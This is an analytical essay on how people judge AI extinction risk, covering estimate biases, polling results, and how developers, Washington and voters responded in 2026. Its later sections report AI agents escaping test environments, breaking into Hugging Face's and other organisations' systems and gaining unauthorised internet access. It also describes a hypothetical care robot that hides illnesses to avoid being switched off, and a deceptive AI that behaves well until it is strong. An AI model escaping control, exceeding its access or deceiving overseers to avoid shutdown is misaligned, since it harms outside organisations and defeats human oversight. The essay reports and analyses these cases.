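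Asking for a percentage may push answers up, because a very small probability takes many zeros to write that way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of a few per cent. Others first saw a list of rare events with their odds and then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was below one in ten million. This is strong evidence that the public's estimates depend on the form of the question. It doesn't show that the lower estimate is better, because a list of very rare events is also an anchor.

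Words may have a similar effect. The term "self-driving car" suggests a driver who makes decisions, while describing the car as carrying out a computation suggests a machine that might break. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that talk of machine consciousness and AI's desires has made the most alarming claims about AI sound more impressive to some people and easier for others to dismiss. The article is sceptical about p(doom) and sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but it adds that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware. Plainer vocabulary would thus remove some bad reasons for fear, but it wouldn't change the fact that the agents broke into another company's computers.

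### Risks that nobody can analyse

The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that ignorance could make people worry too much, although it is usually cited in this debate as a reason they worry too little. He observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse.

Suppose a researcher hears about two new dangers, climate change and misaligned AI, and gives each a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Understanding either one properly would probably make her less worried, since nine in ten such dangers would turn out to be survivable. She can study climate change using tested models and records of past climates, and her estimate for it falls to 0.1%. For misaligned AI, she has only analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems that may differ greatly from later ones, so her estimate stays at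 10%. She now thinks AI is a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, but the difference may only reflect how much she could learn about each.

Ord gave these same figures for the next hundred years in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he called the case for risk from AI the most speculative of any major risk he covered. He had many other reasons for his estimates, so the match doesn't show that he reached them this way.

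Garfinkel adds that the researcher hasn't made a mistake. She can think AI will probably be harmless and still be right to worry about it more than about climate change, because she can't yet rule out the worst. Her conclusion depends on whether 10% was a reasonable starting estimate. Some worried people ask what would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone, as if evidence were needed to bring a high estimate down. Garfinkel starts from a low estimate and wants arguments to raise it. When there is little evidence, people who start far apart will stay far apart, even if neither side is biased.

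The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people worried about AI risk started with estimates that were too high and have adjusted them too little. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that this would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, whereas good ideas usually become harder to find, and the part of a process that is hardest to improve limits the speed of the whole. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he reviews published estimates of existential risk and finds that many rest on very little evidence. His criticism is a good reason to distrust a confident estimate of 50%, but a weaker reason to accept his own estimate of one in five million, since thin evidence can't support that much confidence either.

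People who worry about AI may also be ignorant about society rather than about AI. An engineer who understands a model perfectly may know no more than anyone else about how voters, companies and courts will respond to it. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they report that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that this has not happened.

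### What the worried stand to gain

If shareholdings can bias a developer's judgement, then grants, reputation and a sense of purpose can bias a safety researcher's. A former believer in the risk, with a background in mathematics and computing, has said that people with these skills already have money, respect and enjoyable work, and that trying to save humanity gives them the one thing they lack, cosmic importance. Someone who has moved city and changed career to prevent a catastrophe would also find it painful to decide that it was never likely.

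Selection may matter even more. The people most frightened of AI may be the ones who become safety researchers, just as the most optimistic may be the ones who start AI companies. If so, agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, even if they all reasoned honestly.

Financial incentives mostly favour thinking AI is safe. At the end of 2025, foundations were spending at most a few hundred million dollars a year on AI safety, a small fraction of the leading AI companies' revenue. Many safety researchers could earn more by joining a company's product team. The feeling of doing important work encourages people to think AI is dangerous, but an engineer also gets plenty of that feeling from believing she is building the most important technology in history.

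### Whether warnings are advertisements

Many sceptics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger on purpose. A warning could make a product sound powerful, or it could lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Breakthrough Journal mentions another theory, that the companies want to slow down because they can no longer afford a race that none of them can win. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports Thorstad's 2024 argument that companies also use talk of existential risk to appear responsible and to distract from the harm they do now.

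The lawyer Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, criticizes Anthropic's Dario Amodei in *Slippery slop*, an opinion article from around the time of the White House accord on AI in September 2026. She notes that he combined warnings about the end of humanity with a proposal that would let AI companies police themselves. He also wanted an antitrust exemption so that they could agree to slow down. Khan recalls that Meta set up its own oversight from about 2018, apparently to keep regulators away, and that trials later revealed it had hidden evidence of harm to children. Her suspicion of Amodei leads her to ask for stricter rules than he does, with mandatory tests and personal liability for executives, but not to conclude that AI is safe.

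Industries that sell dangerous products have usually played down the danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives tobacco and energy as examples, and points out that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. It would also be a poor way to sell software to a bank, which wants assurance that the product will follow instructions.

Warnings are even harder to explain as marketing when the speaker gives something up to make them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He kept the shares after OpenAI dropped this condition. OpenAI has also paused training twice since July 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

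An example with invented numbers shows why a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. Suppose an observer thinks an AI executive is equally likely to be sincere or merely selling. If 60% of sincere executives and 40% of those merely selling give alarming speeches, hearing one should raise her confidence in his sincerity from 50% to only 60%. If 5% of sincere executives would resign and give up their shares, but only 0.5% of the others would, seeing him do so should raise it from 50% to 91%.

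Some warnings that look like sacrifices are not. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and a company that does so is harder to sue, so the statement was neither advertising nor a sacrifice. OpenAI's pauses delayed its work, but they followed incidents that had already embarrassed it, and they are better evidence of its fear of another incident than of its views on extinction risk. Even a resignation proves only that the person sincerely believes the warning, and a sincere belief can be wrong or the product of motivated reasoning.

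### Forecasts that ran too fast

Most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but the people most worried about AI have sometimes overestimated how fast it would advance. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they found that progress had been roughly 65–75% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed two years after its publication would arrive eight to thirteen months late.

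The median date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting platform Metaculus also moved later between 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The forecast is for when a single system will pass a particular set of tests, including an old video game. Some of the delay may reflect forecasters' doubt that anyone will bother to build such a system, rather than an expectation of slower progress.

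Enthusiasts make this mistake too. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls that someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a field in 2017 and predicted that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. A prediction like this is easy to remember because it was so wrong, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

A forecast that predicted AI progress a year too early is only weak evidence that its author overestimates the danger, and a forecast that was too late is similarly weak evidence of underestimating it. Kornbluh reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. If other companies see the same acceleration, the 2025 shortfall may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that self-improvement is the development that would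 make them more likely to be wrong.

### Which causes push both ways

Some causes could as easily make a person too worried as too calm, while others usually push in one direction. The second column describes an observation that would help show whether a cause is affecting someone's judgment.

| Cause and usual direction | What would tell |
|---|---|
| **Vivid examples:** both ways. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, but many people remember films about one. | Estimates jump after a film or a scenario and drift back within weeks, with no new evidence in between. |
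| **Combining several steps:** both ways. A story makes a chain of events look likely, and a list of separate steps can make it look too unlikely. | The same people give very different totals when they estimate the whole risk and when they multiply the steps. |
| **Anchoring:** both ways, depending on the number. | People who see 0.01% before they answer give much lower figures than people who see 10%. |
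| **Straight-line forecasting:** mainly towards calm, as long as AI keeps improving exponentially. | Forecasts of AI's abilities remain too low after forecasters have seen their earlier errors. |
| **Money in AI companies:** beliefs mainly towards calm, public statements either way. | Employees become more worried after they sell their shares. |
| **Purpose and status in AI safety:** mainly towards worry. | Researchers become less worried after they leave the field, or they publish alarming results more readily than reassuring ones. |
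| **Lack of evidence:** towards wherever the person started. | Estimates that began far apart come together on the parts of the question that researchers manage to settle. |

Causes that push estimates of the risk in opposite directions act on different people, so they don't cancel out. An engineer with shares in an AI company may be too calm, a campaigner may be too worried, and a legislator may not have thought about the risk. The average of their estimates could look sensible even though none of them has judged the evidence well.

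The clearest test would be to follow people who change jobs. Researchers could ask staff at AI companies and safety organisations for a private estimate of the risk each year, and keep asking after they leave. If the engineers grow more worried after selling their shares, and the safety researchers grow calmer after moving to other work, both groups were probably biased towards what suited them. The size of each change would roughly show which group was more biased. Some people may leave because they have already changed their minds, but researchers could partly correct for this by asking them well before they decide to go and giving most weight to those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's move.

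## Whether concern and action rose with capability, 2023 to 2026

AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. METR estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could do half of the tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. Three years later, METR put this task length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, over 270 times as long, though it warns that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

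If more capable AI were enough to make people take the risk seriously, the public should have grown steadily more concerned over these years, voters should have given the subject more weight, and companies and governments should have taken stronger precautions. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a voter may believe that AI could kill everyone and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

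### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI throughout the period. One exception is Pew Research Center's question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021, and 52% were in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It stayed between 50% and 52% in later surveys.

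Public concern about AI rose when most people first encountered a capable chatbot, then stopped rising while AI kept improving. This fits the view that people hadn't been paying attention until ChatGPT made them think about AI, and that later models, which were much better but looked much the same, gave them little reason to think again. Concern also didn't fade with the novelty, which is consistent with Sisco and colleagues' finding that people can stop paying attention to a danger without worrying less about it.

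Concern among Americans under 30 kept rising and reached 55% in 2026, while among older people it rose mainly in the first two years. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults' attitudes towards AI worsened the most in 2026. Americans' attitudes had improved over the previous two years, while AI was advancing quickly.

Average trust in AI also held steady while Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that about 46% of Americans trusted AI to act in the public interest in both late 2024 and August 2026. Over that period, trust fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups had access to the same AI, so its abilities can't explain the opposite shifts. A likelier cause is that the industry had grown close to a Republican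 president. Partisan sorting, which was hard to find in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, had therefore begun on trust, although 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

None of these questions is about catastrophe, so someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing any of her answers. The best available comparison over time is rough. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The questions and samples differ too much for the three-point drop to mean anything, but the figures give no sign of a large rise.

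Fear for jobs did keep growing. In the Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a faster change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Because people can watch a chatbot do part of their own work but can't observe a future system escaping control, improvements in AI may raise concern mainly about harms they can see for themselves.

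### How the wording moved the results in autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked directly about extinction in autumn 2026, after AI agents had attacked a company and the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about extinction in October (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument before the incidents.

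| Answer | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Published 30 September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 63% |
| A "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | October | 33% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 29 May–3 June | 27% |
| "Almost certain" that advanced AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 17% |

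A single spread of opinion could produce all five figures, because fewer people agree as the wording gets stricter. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well be concerned about it without thinking it likely, and anyone who is almost certain of it must also think it likely. A campaigner could therefore correctly say that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction, and a sceptic could correctly reply that five in six are not convinced it is coming.

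Probably fewer than one in six Americans really expect AI to destroy humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with percentages and odds suggests that most people don't have a firm number in mind when a pollster asks. Some respondents may choose "almost certain" to show how much they dislike AI.

Answers to questions about slowing down depend just as much on the options offered. In Politico's poll, 48% said that AI was good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of Politico's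 48% may have wanted a slowdown and chosen a pause as the closest option.

News reports often treat small changes between polls as trends. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, but the margin for the change is larger because both polls have sampling error. If August's margin was the same, the margin for the change is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is more than the 3-point rise. Opinion may have shifted a little, but the two polls aren't enough to show that it did. The 39% was also the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking, but the series began only in March.

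The same poll found that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the reverse. Large majorities had also favored caution in answer to different questions before the summer's events, when no agent had yet attacked anyone. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China.

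### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

Believing that AI was dangerous barely affected how highly voters ranked it as an issue. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and named AI. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, and the true gap could be somewhat larger, but most people who thought extinction likely did not treat it as a reason to change what they wanted from politicians.

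The finite pool of worry is one possible explanation. Another is the distance Carlsmith describes, where a voter may agree that extinction is likely without feeling it. A third is that she may think politicians can do nothing about it, in which case leaving AI off her list is reasonable. The poll results don't distinguish between these explanations.

AI had become a more visible subject by the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Yet when CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.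 This result is less striking than it seems, because roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living.

People's objections to data centres are mostly not about AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers who questioned 1,000 adults in August, found that 65% opposed having one built nearby. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers. Opposition seems to have been just as strong before the summer's incidents, since 65% also opposed a data centre in their community in the March Quinnipiac poll.

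Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only added planning rules. The institute favours free markets and light regulation, but its caution is justified here, because people can vote against a data centre over noise without having a view on whether anyone can control the models it runs.

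### What moved the public, and what did not

Job fears and objections to data centres were strong before July 2026, so the summer's events can't have caused them. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that, of 4,446 adults polled in August 2025, 71% already worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% worried about the electricity it uses. The events' effect on opinion is harder to measure, because the incidents and the insiders' warnings came within weeks of each other and in the middle of an election campaign.

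The most useful comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% before the incidents and 53% after them, a difference too small to indicate a change. If the incidents and warnings had changed people's general opinion of AI by much, the poll should have shown it. But the question was about daily life, and people may have thought an attack on a company few of them had heard of was irrelevant to that.

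Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face. In September, 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The focus groups were small, and people exaggerate how closely they follow the news. Even so, the insiders' warnings probably reached more people than news of the attack did, though the attack may have been more persuasive to those who learned of it. If so, people missed the more convincing evidence, which would fit the view that they are not paying attention.

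Many people also discounted the warnings. About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The survey followed a summer in which AI agents had acted on their own, but 52% of respondents still worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Both kinds of harm are possible, so the majority hasn't made an error, but the summer's incidents were evidence about autonomous agents.

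The incidents may have raised public concern about hacking in particular. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk to jobs and 33% saw a high risk of extinction. No earlier poll asked the same question, so we can't tell how much of the concern about hacking is new.

### How developers responded to the incidents

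In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, and at first neither company knew. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests that went back to April. For the developers, these events came close to a natural experiment, because the companies had new evidence about how their systems behaved but the same competitors and investors. Companies that had been moving fast mainly because they didn't know the danger would now change course, while companies driven mainly by incentives would do only as much as they could without falling behind.

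Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. The pause lasted two weeks for the models OpenAI was preparing for release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" on its own scale for cybersecurity dangers.

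On 20 September a research model got limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. It made this public on 23 October. Reuters reported that in late September the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

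OpenAI stopped twice and gave up a product launch, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. But it resumed in 11 days, so it had not concluded that its systems were too dangerous to build. It seems to have treated each incident as a fault to repair, and to have started again once the repair was made. That is sensible if the incidents came from particular weaknesses in its security, but if they came from what the models were inclined to do, repairing the security leaves the cause in place. Something similar happened at NASA, which redesigned its booster rockets after *Challenger* and then grew used to a different fault.

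Some warnings apparently came early and led to nothing. The Express Tribune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April, and the company disclosed it at the end of July. If nobody with authority knew in the meantime, this fits the account of organisations in which bad news doesn't reach the people who could act on it. It would be worse if someone with authority did know and failed to act.

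OpenAI and outside evaluators found more problems once they looked for them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. The disclosures suggest that in July even OpenAI did not know how often its agents had acted without authorisation.

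### Calls to slow down, and one company that did

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

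This fits the developer in Grace's arms-race game who would hold back only if her rivals did, and so asks for rules that bind everyone. The incidents may have changed Amodei's view of the danger, but they need not have. They also made it easier to ask for such rules, because competitors who had just had embarrassing failures were less likely to refuse in public.

Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The game makes this delay harder to explain. Amodei said no particular incident had caused it, and that the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks a substantial sacrifice, since American AI companies are rarely more than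 a few months apart. If AI's abilities double about every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, six weeks is about a third of a doubling.

The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because Anthropic gave something up and no rival had to do the same. It also runs against the reasoning behind Anthropic's decision in February to stop promising to pause even without a significant lead. But the company may have given up less than it seemed. It had completed a record $81 billion share offering eleven days earlier, so it had money and no longer had to win over investors for the sale. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A new stock can move for many reasons in one day, and the whole sector had just fallen sharply, but investors clearly did not punish the company for slowing down.

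Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first. A delay of six weeks does little to offset the doubled pace of improvement that METR had found at Anthropic. Several other technology leaders were not asking for a delay at all. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes Altman describing setbacks as part of a journey that, overall, was creating "huge value". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told Congress that America had to win the global competition.

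### What Washington did

President Trump rejected the chief executives' call for an AI slowdown within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that whoever wins with AI wins. Trump later called warnings about AI a "hoax". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China, and adds that he and his allies dismissed the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Seeing AI as a race explains this response better than ignorance does, because the news had been full of the incidents and the warnings for weeks.

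His position was unpopular. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that in October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But a president can ignore a majority that votes on other issues, so the low priority voters gave to AI may matter more for policy than how many of them were worried.

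Two weeks after refusing to slow down, the administration took two steps to address AI accidents. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Neither step asked anyone to slow down, which is consistent with a government that wants to win the AI race but recognizes that American systems can also cause accidents.

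The accord's later details follow the summer's incidents closely. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency quoting the White House, adds that they would publish a plan for technical controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Jones and Baumgartner's work on attention predicts this kind of response, aimed at whichever part of the problem made the news. The promised controls may prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they don't cover every way people could lose control of an AI.

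Diplomacy with China moved more slowly. After a second meeting with Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). At the same news conference he threatened very large penalties for American companies that built data centres abroad, saying China would take the centres. He seems to have pursued joint safety measures while still describing nearly everything else about AI as a race.

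### What the midterms changed

The elections changed politicians' incentives more clearly than their beliefs. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million on candidates, and 41 of the 48 it backed won seats in Congress. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules and is unrelated to the London pollster of the same name, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The difference in success is weak evidence of what voters wanted, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI, according to NDTV Profit.

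Both groups depend on money from the industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised came from Anthropic. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican in Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. A company's staff can also be part of its incentives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after his employees objected.

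The Democrats won control of Congress after many of them had campaigned against the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that the new majority must protect Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". A former adviser to President Biden told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. By early December, lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting rules.

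Any federal law still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. For anyone worried about catastrophe, a more likely problem is that the winning candidates mostly promised to act on data centres, jobs and the power of rich companies. A Congress that kept those promises could restrict where companies build and what they pay for electricity without requiring anyone to test whether the models stay under control.

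## Strategies that wait for the danger to become obvious

Some people hope that society will deal with AI risk once the danger is obvious. Those who prefer to wait and see would spend little on precautions until the evidence improves. Others count on a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that could lead people to take a larger danger seriously. Some companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution once an AI system shows a stated capability. These rely less on good judgement later, because the company decides in advance what to do. But somebody still has to notice the capability, and the company has to keep its promise.

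### Why people might solve the problems once they see them

The best argument for waiting comes from Rohin Shah (2020) in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, expects AI to improve gradually, so that weak systems will show most of the problems before strong ones can do irreparable harm. He also expects developers to fix those problems, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers.

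Shah also worried less than most researchers about competition. He argued that a developer who races a little faster gains a little more control over the future but makes extinction a little more likely, which is not worth it even for a selfish person. He said he would worry more if racing could win a decisive advantage, or if powerful systems arrived while people still disagreed about whether the risk was real.

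In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah gave an "extremely rough" estimate of about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who specialise in protecting the long-term future. If AI improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, with much less confidence. These figures imply that he gave such a jump at most about a 14% chance, since 0.14 × 70% already makes up the whole 10% risk. His optimism therefore depends heavily on AI improving gradually.

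The newsletter summarised interviews with three other researchers who were fairly optimistic. Adam Gleave thought that AI researchers neglected safety because it seemed too early to work on it, and that they would eventually solve the problems. Paul Christiano said he would learn most from more powerful systems, for example if one turned on its makers without doing serious damage. The economist Robin Hanson thought that about a hundred people were enough for now, because effort achieves more once there is a concrete design to work on. He also feared that thousands of enthusiasts predicting doom would teach the public to ignore later warnings.

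### Whether developers would repair the cause or only the symptom

Shah thought his disagreement with pessimists probably came down to whether developers would solve problems or only patch them. One commenter on the newsletter expected patches and cited the history of image generators. Starting in 2014, a new type of generator produced much sharper pictures than older ones, but it often failed to produce whole classes of images. Researchers adopted new measures of quality on which it did well, and the commenter considered most of their later repairs hacks.

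Shah replied that a missing class of pictures does little harm, so the researchers may have chosen sensibly. He argued similarly that companies keep using biased algorithms because they think the benefits outweigh the harm, not because they believe they have removed the bias. He expected people to take a problem seriously when it was both very bad and clearly real. Extinction would be very bad, but the evidence for that risk was not yet clear, so he thought people's calm in 2020 was a poor guide to how they would respond to better evidence.

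Another commenter doubted that clear evidence would come in time. The Chernobyl accident frightened the nuclear industry into taking more care, but an AI able to cause a comparable disaster might be only slightly less capable than one that nobody could control. Shah thought a much smaller event would be enough, such as a death caused by a care robot that hid its patients' illnesses to avoid being switched off.

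The commenter answered that an algorithm used in health care had already made poor decisions about many patients because its makers gave it the wrong objective. Shah had not heard of the case, which the commenter took as a sign that such events pass unnoticed. Shah then made his prediction more precise, saying that people would take notice if they believed that AGI was near and an AI had deliberately caused a problem, knowing that its makers did not want it to.

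Events in the summer of 2026 nearly met both conditions, though people dispute whether OpenAI's agents understood that nobody wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The response was stronger than the pessimists in this exchange expected, but each of OpenAI's pauses in training ended within weeks.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked Shah what researchers would do after a warning. He feared that AI companies would behave like energy companies, some of which played down the dangers of their products. He thought that by then AI would be making large profits and helping many people, experts would disagree about the remaining risk, and the subject would become political. Shah answered that climate change hardly affects the heads of energy companies personally, whereas extinction would kill the heads of AI companies too. He expected developers to stop if everyone knew that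 building AGI could destroy the world, and knew that everyone else knew it.

That condition is hard to meet. AI experts still disagreed about the risk in 2026, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Shah himself wrote during the exchange that conversations with other researchers had made him less optimistic about races between developers.

### What Shah has said since

In December 2025 Shah said on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he still expected to see many problems in advance. But he said an AI with harmful aims might behave well until it was strong enough to achieve them, so safety methods that work before that point must also work after it, when failure could be final. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of current systems, because his original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can't follow.

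Shah also had some evidence that progress in AI changes people's minds about risk. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their views on safety. With perhaps one exception, they all named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4. This supports the strategy of waiting, at least for people who work closely with AI. But the answers don't show how many researchers changed their minds, or whether they did anything differently as a result.

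Noticing a problem is also easier than getting a large company to fix it. Shah said that a change to Gemini, Google's main AI model, can unexpectedly damage any of the hundred or so other things it has to do well. Google therefore makes only a few safety improvements at a time. His team advises on whether to release a model but can't veto a release.

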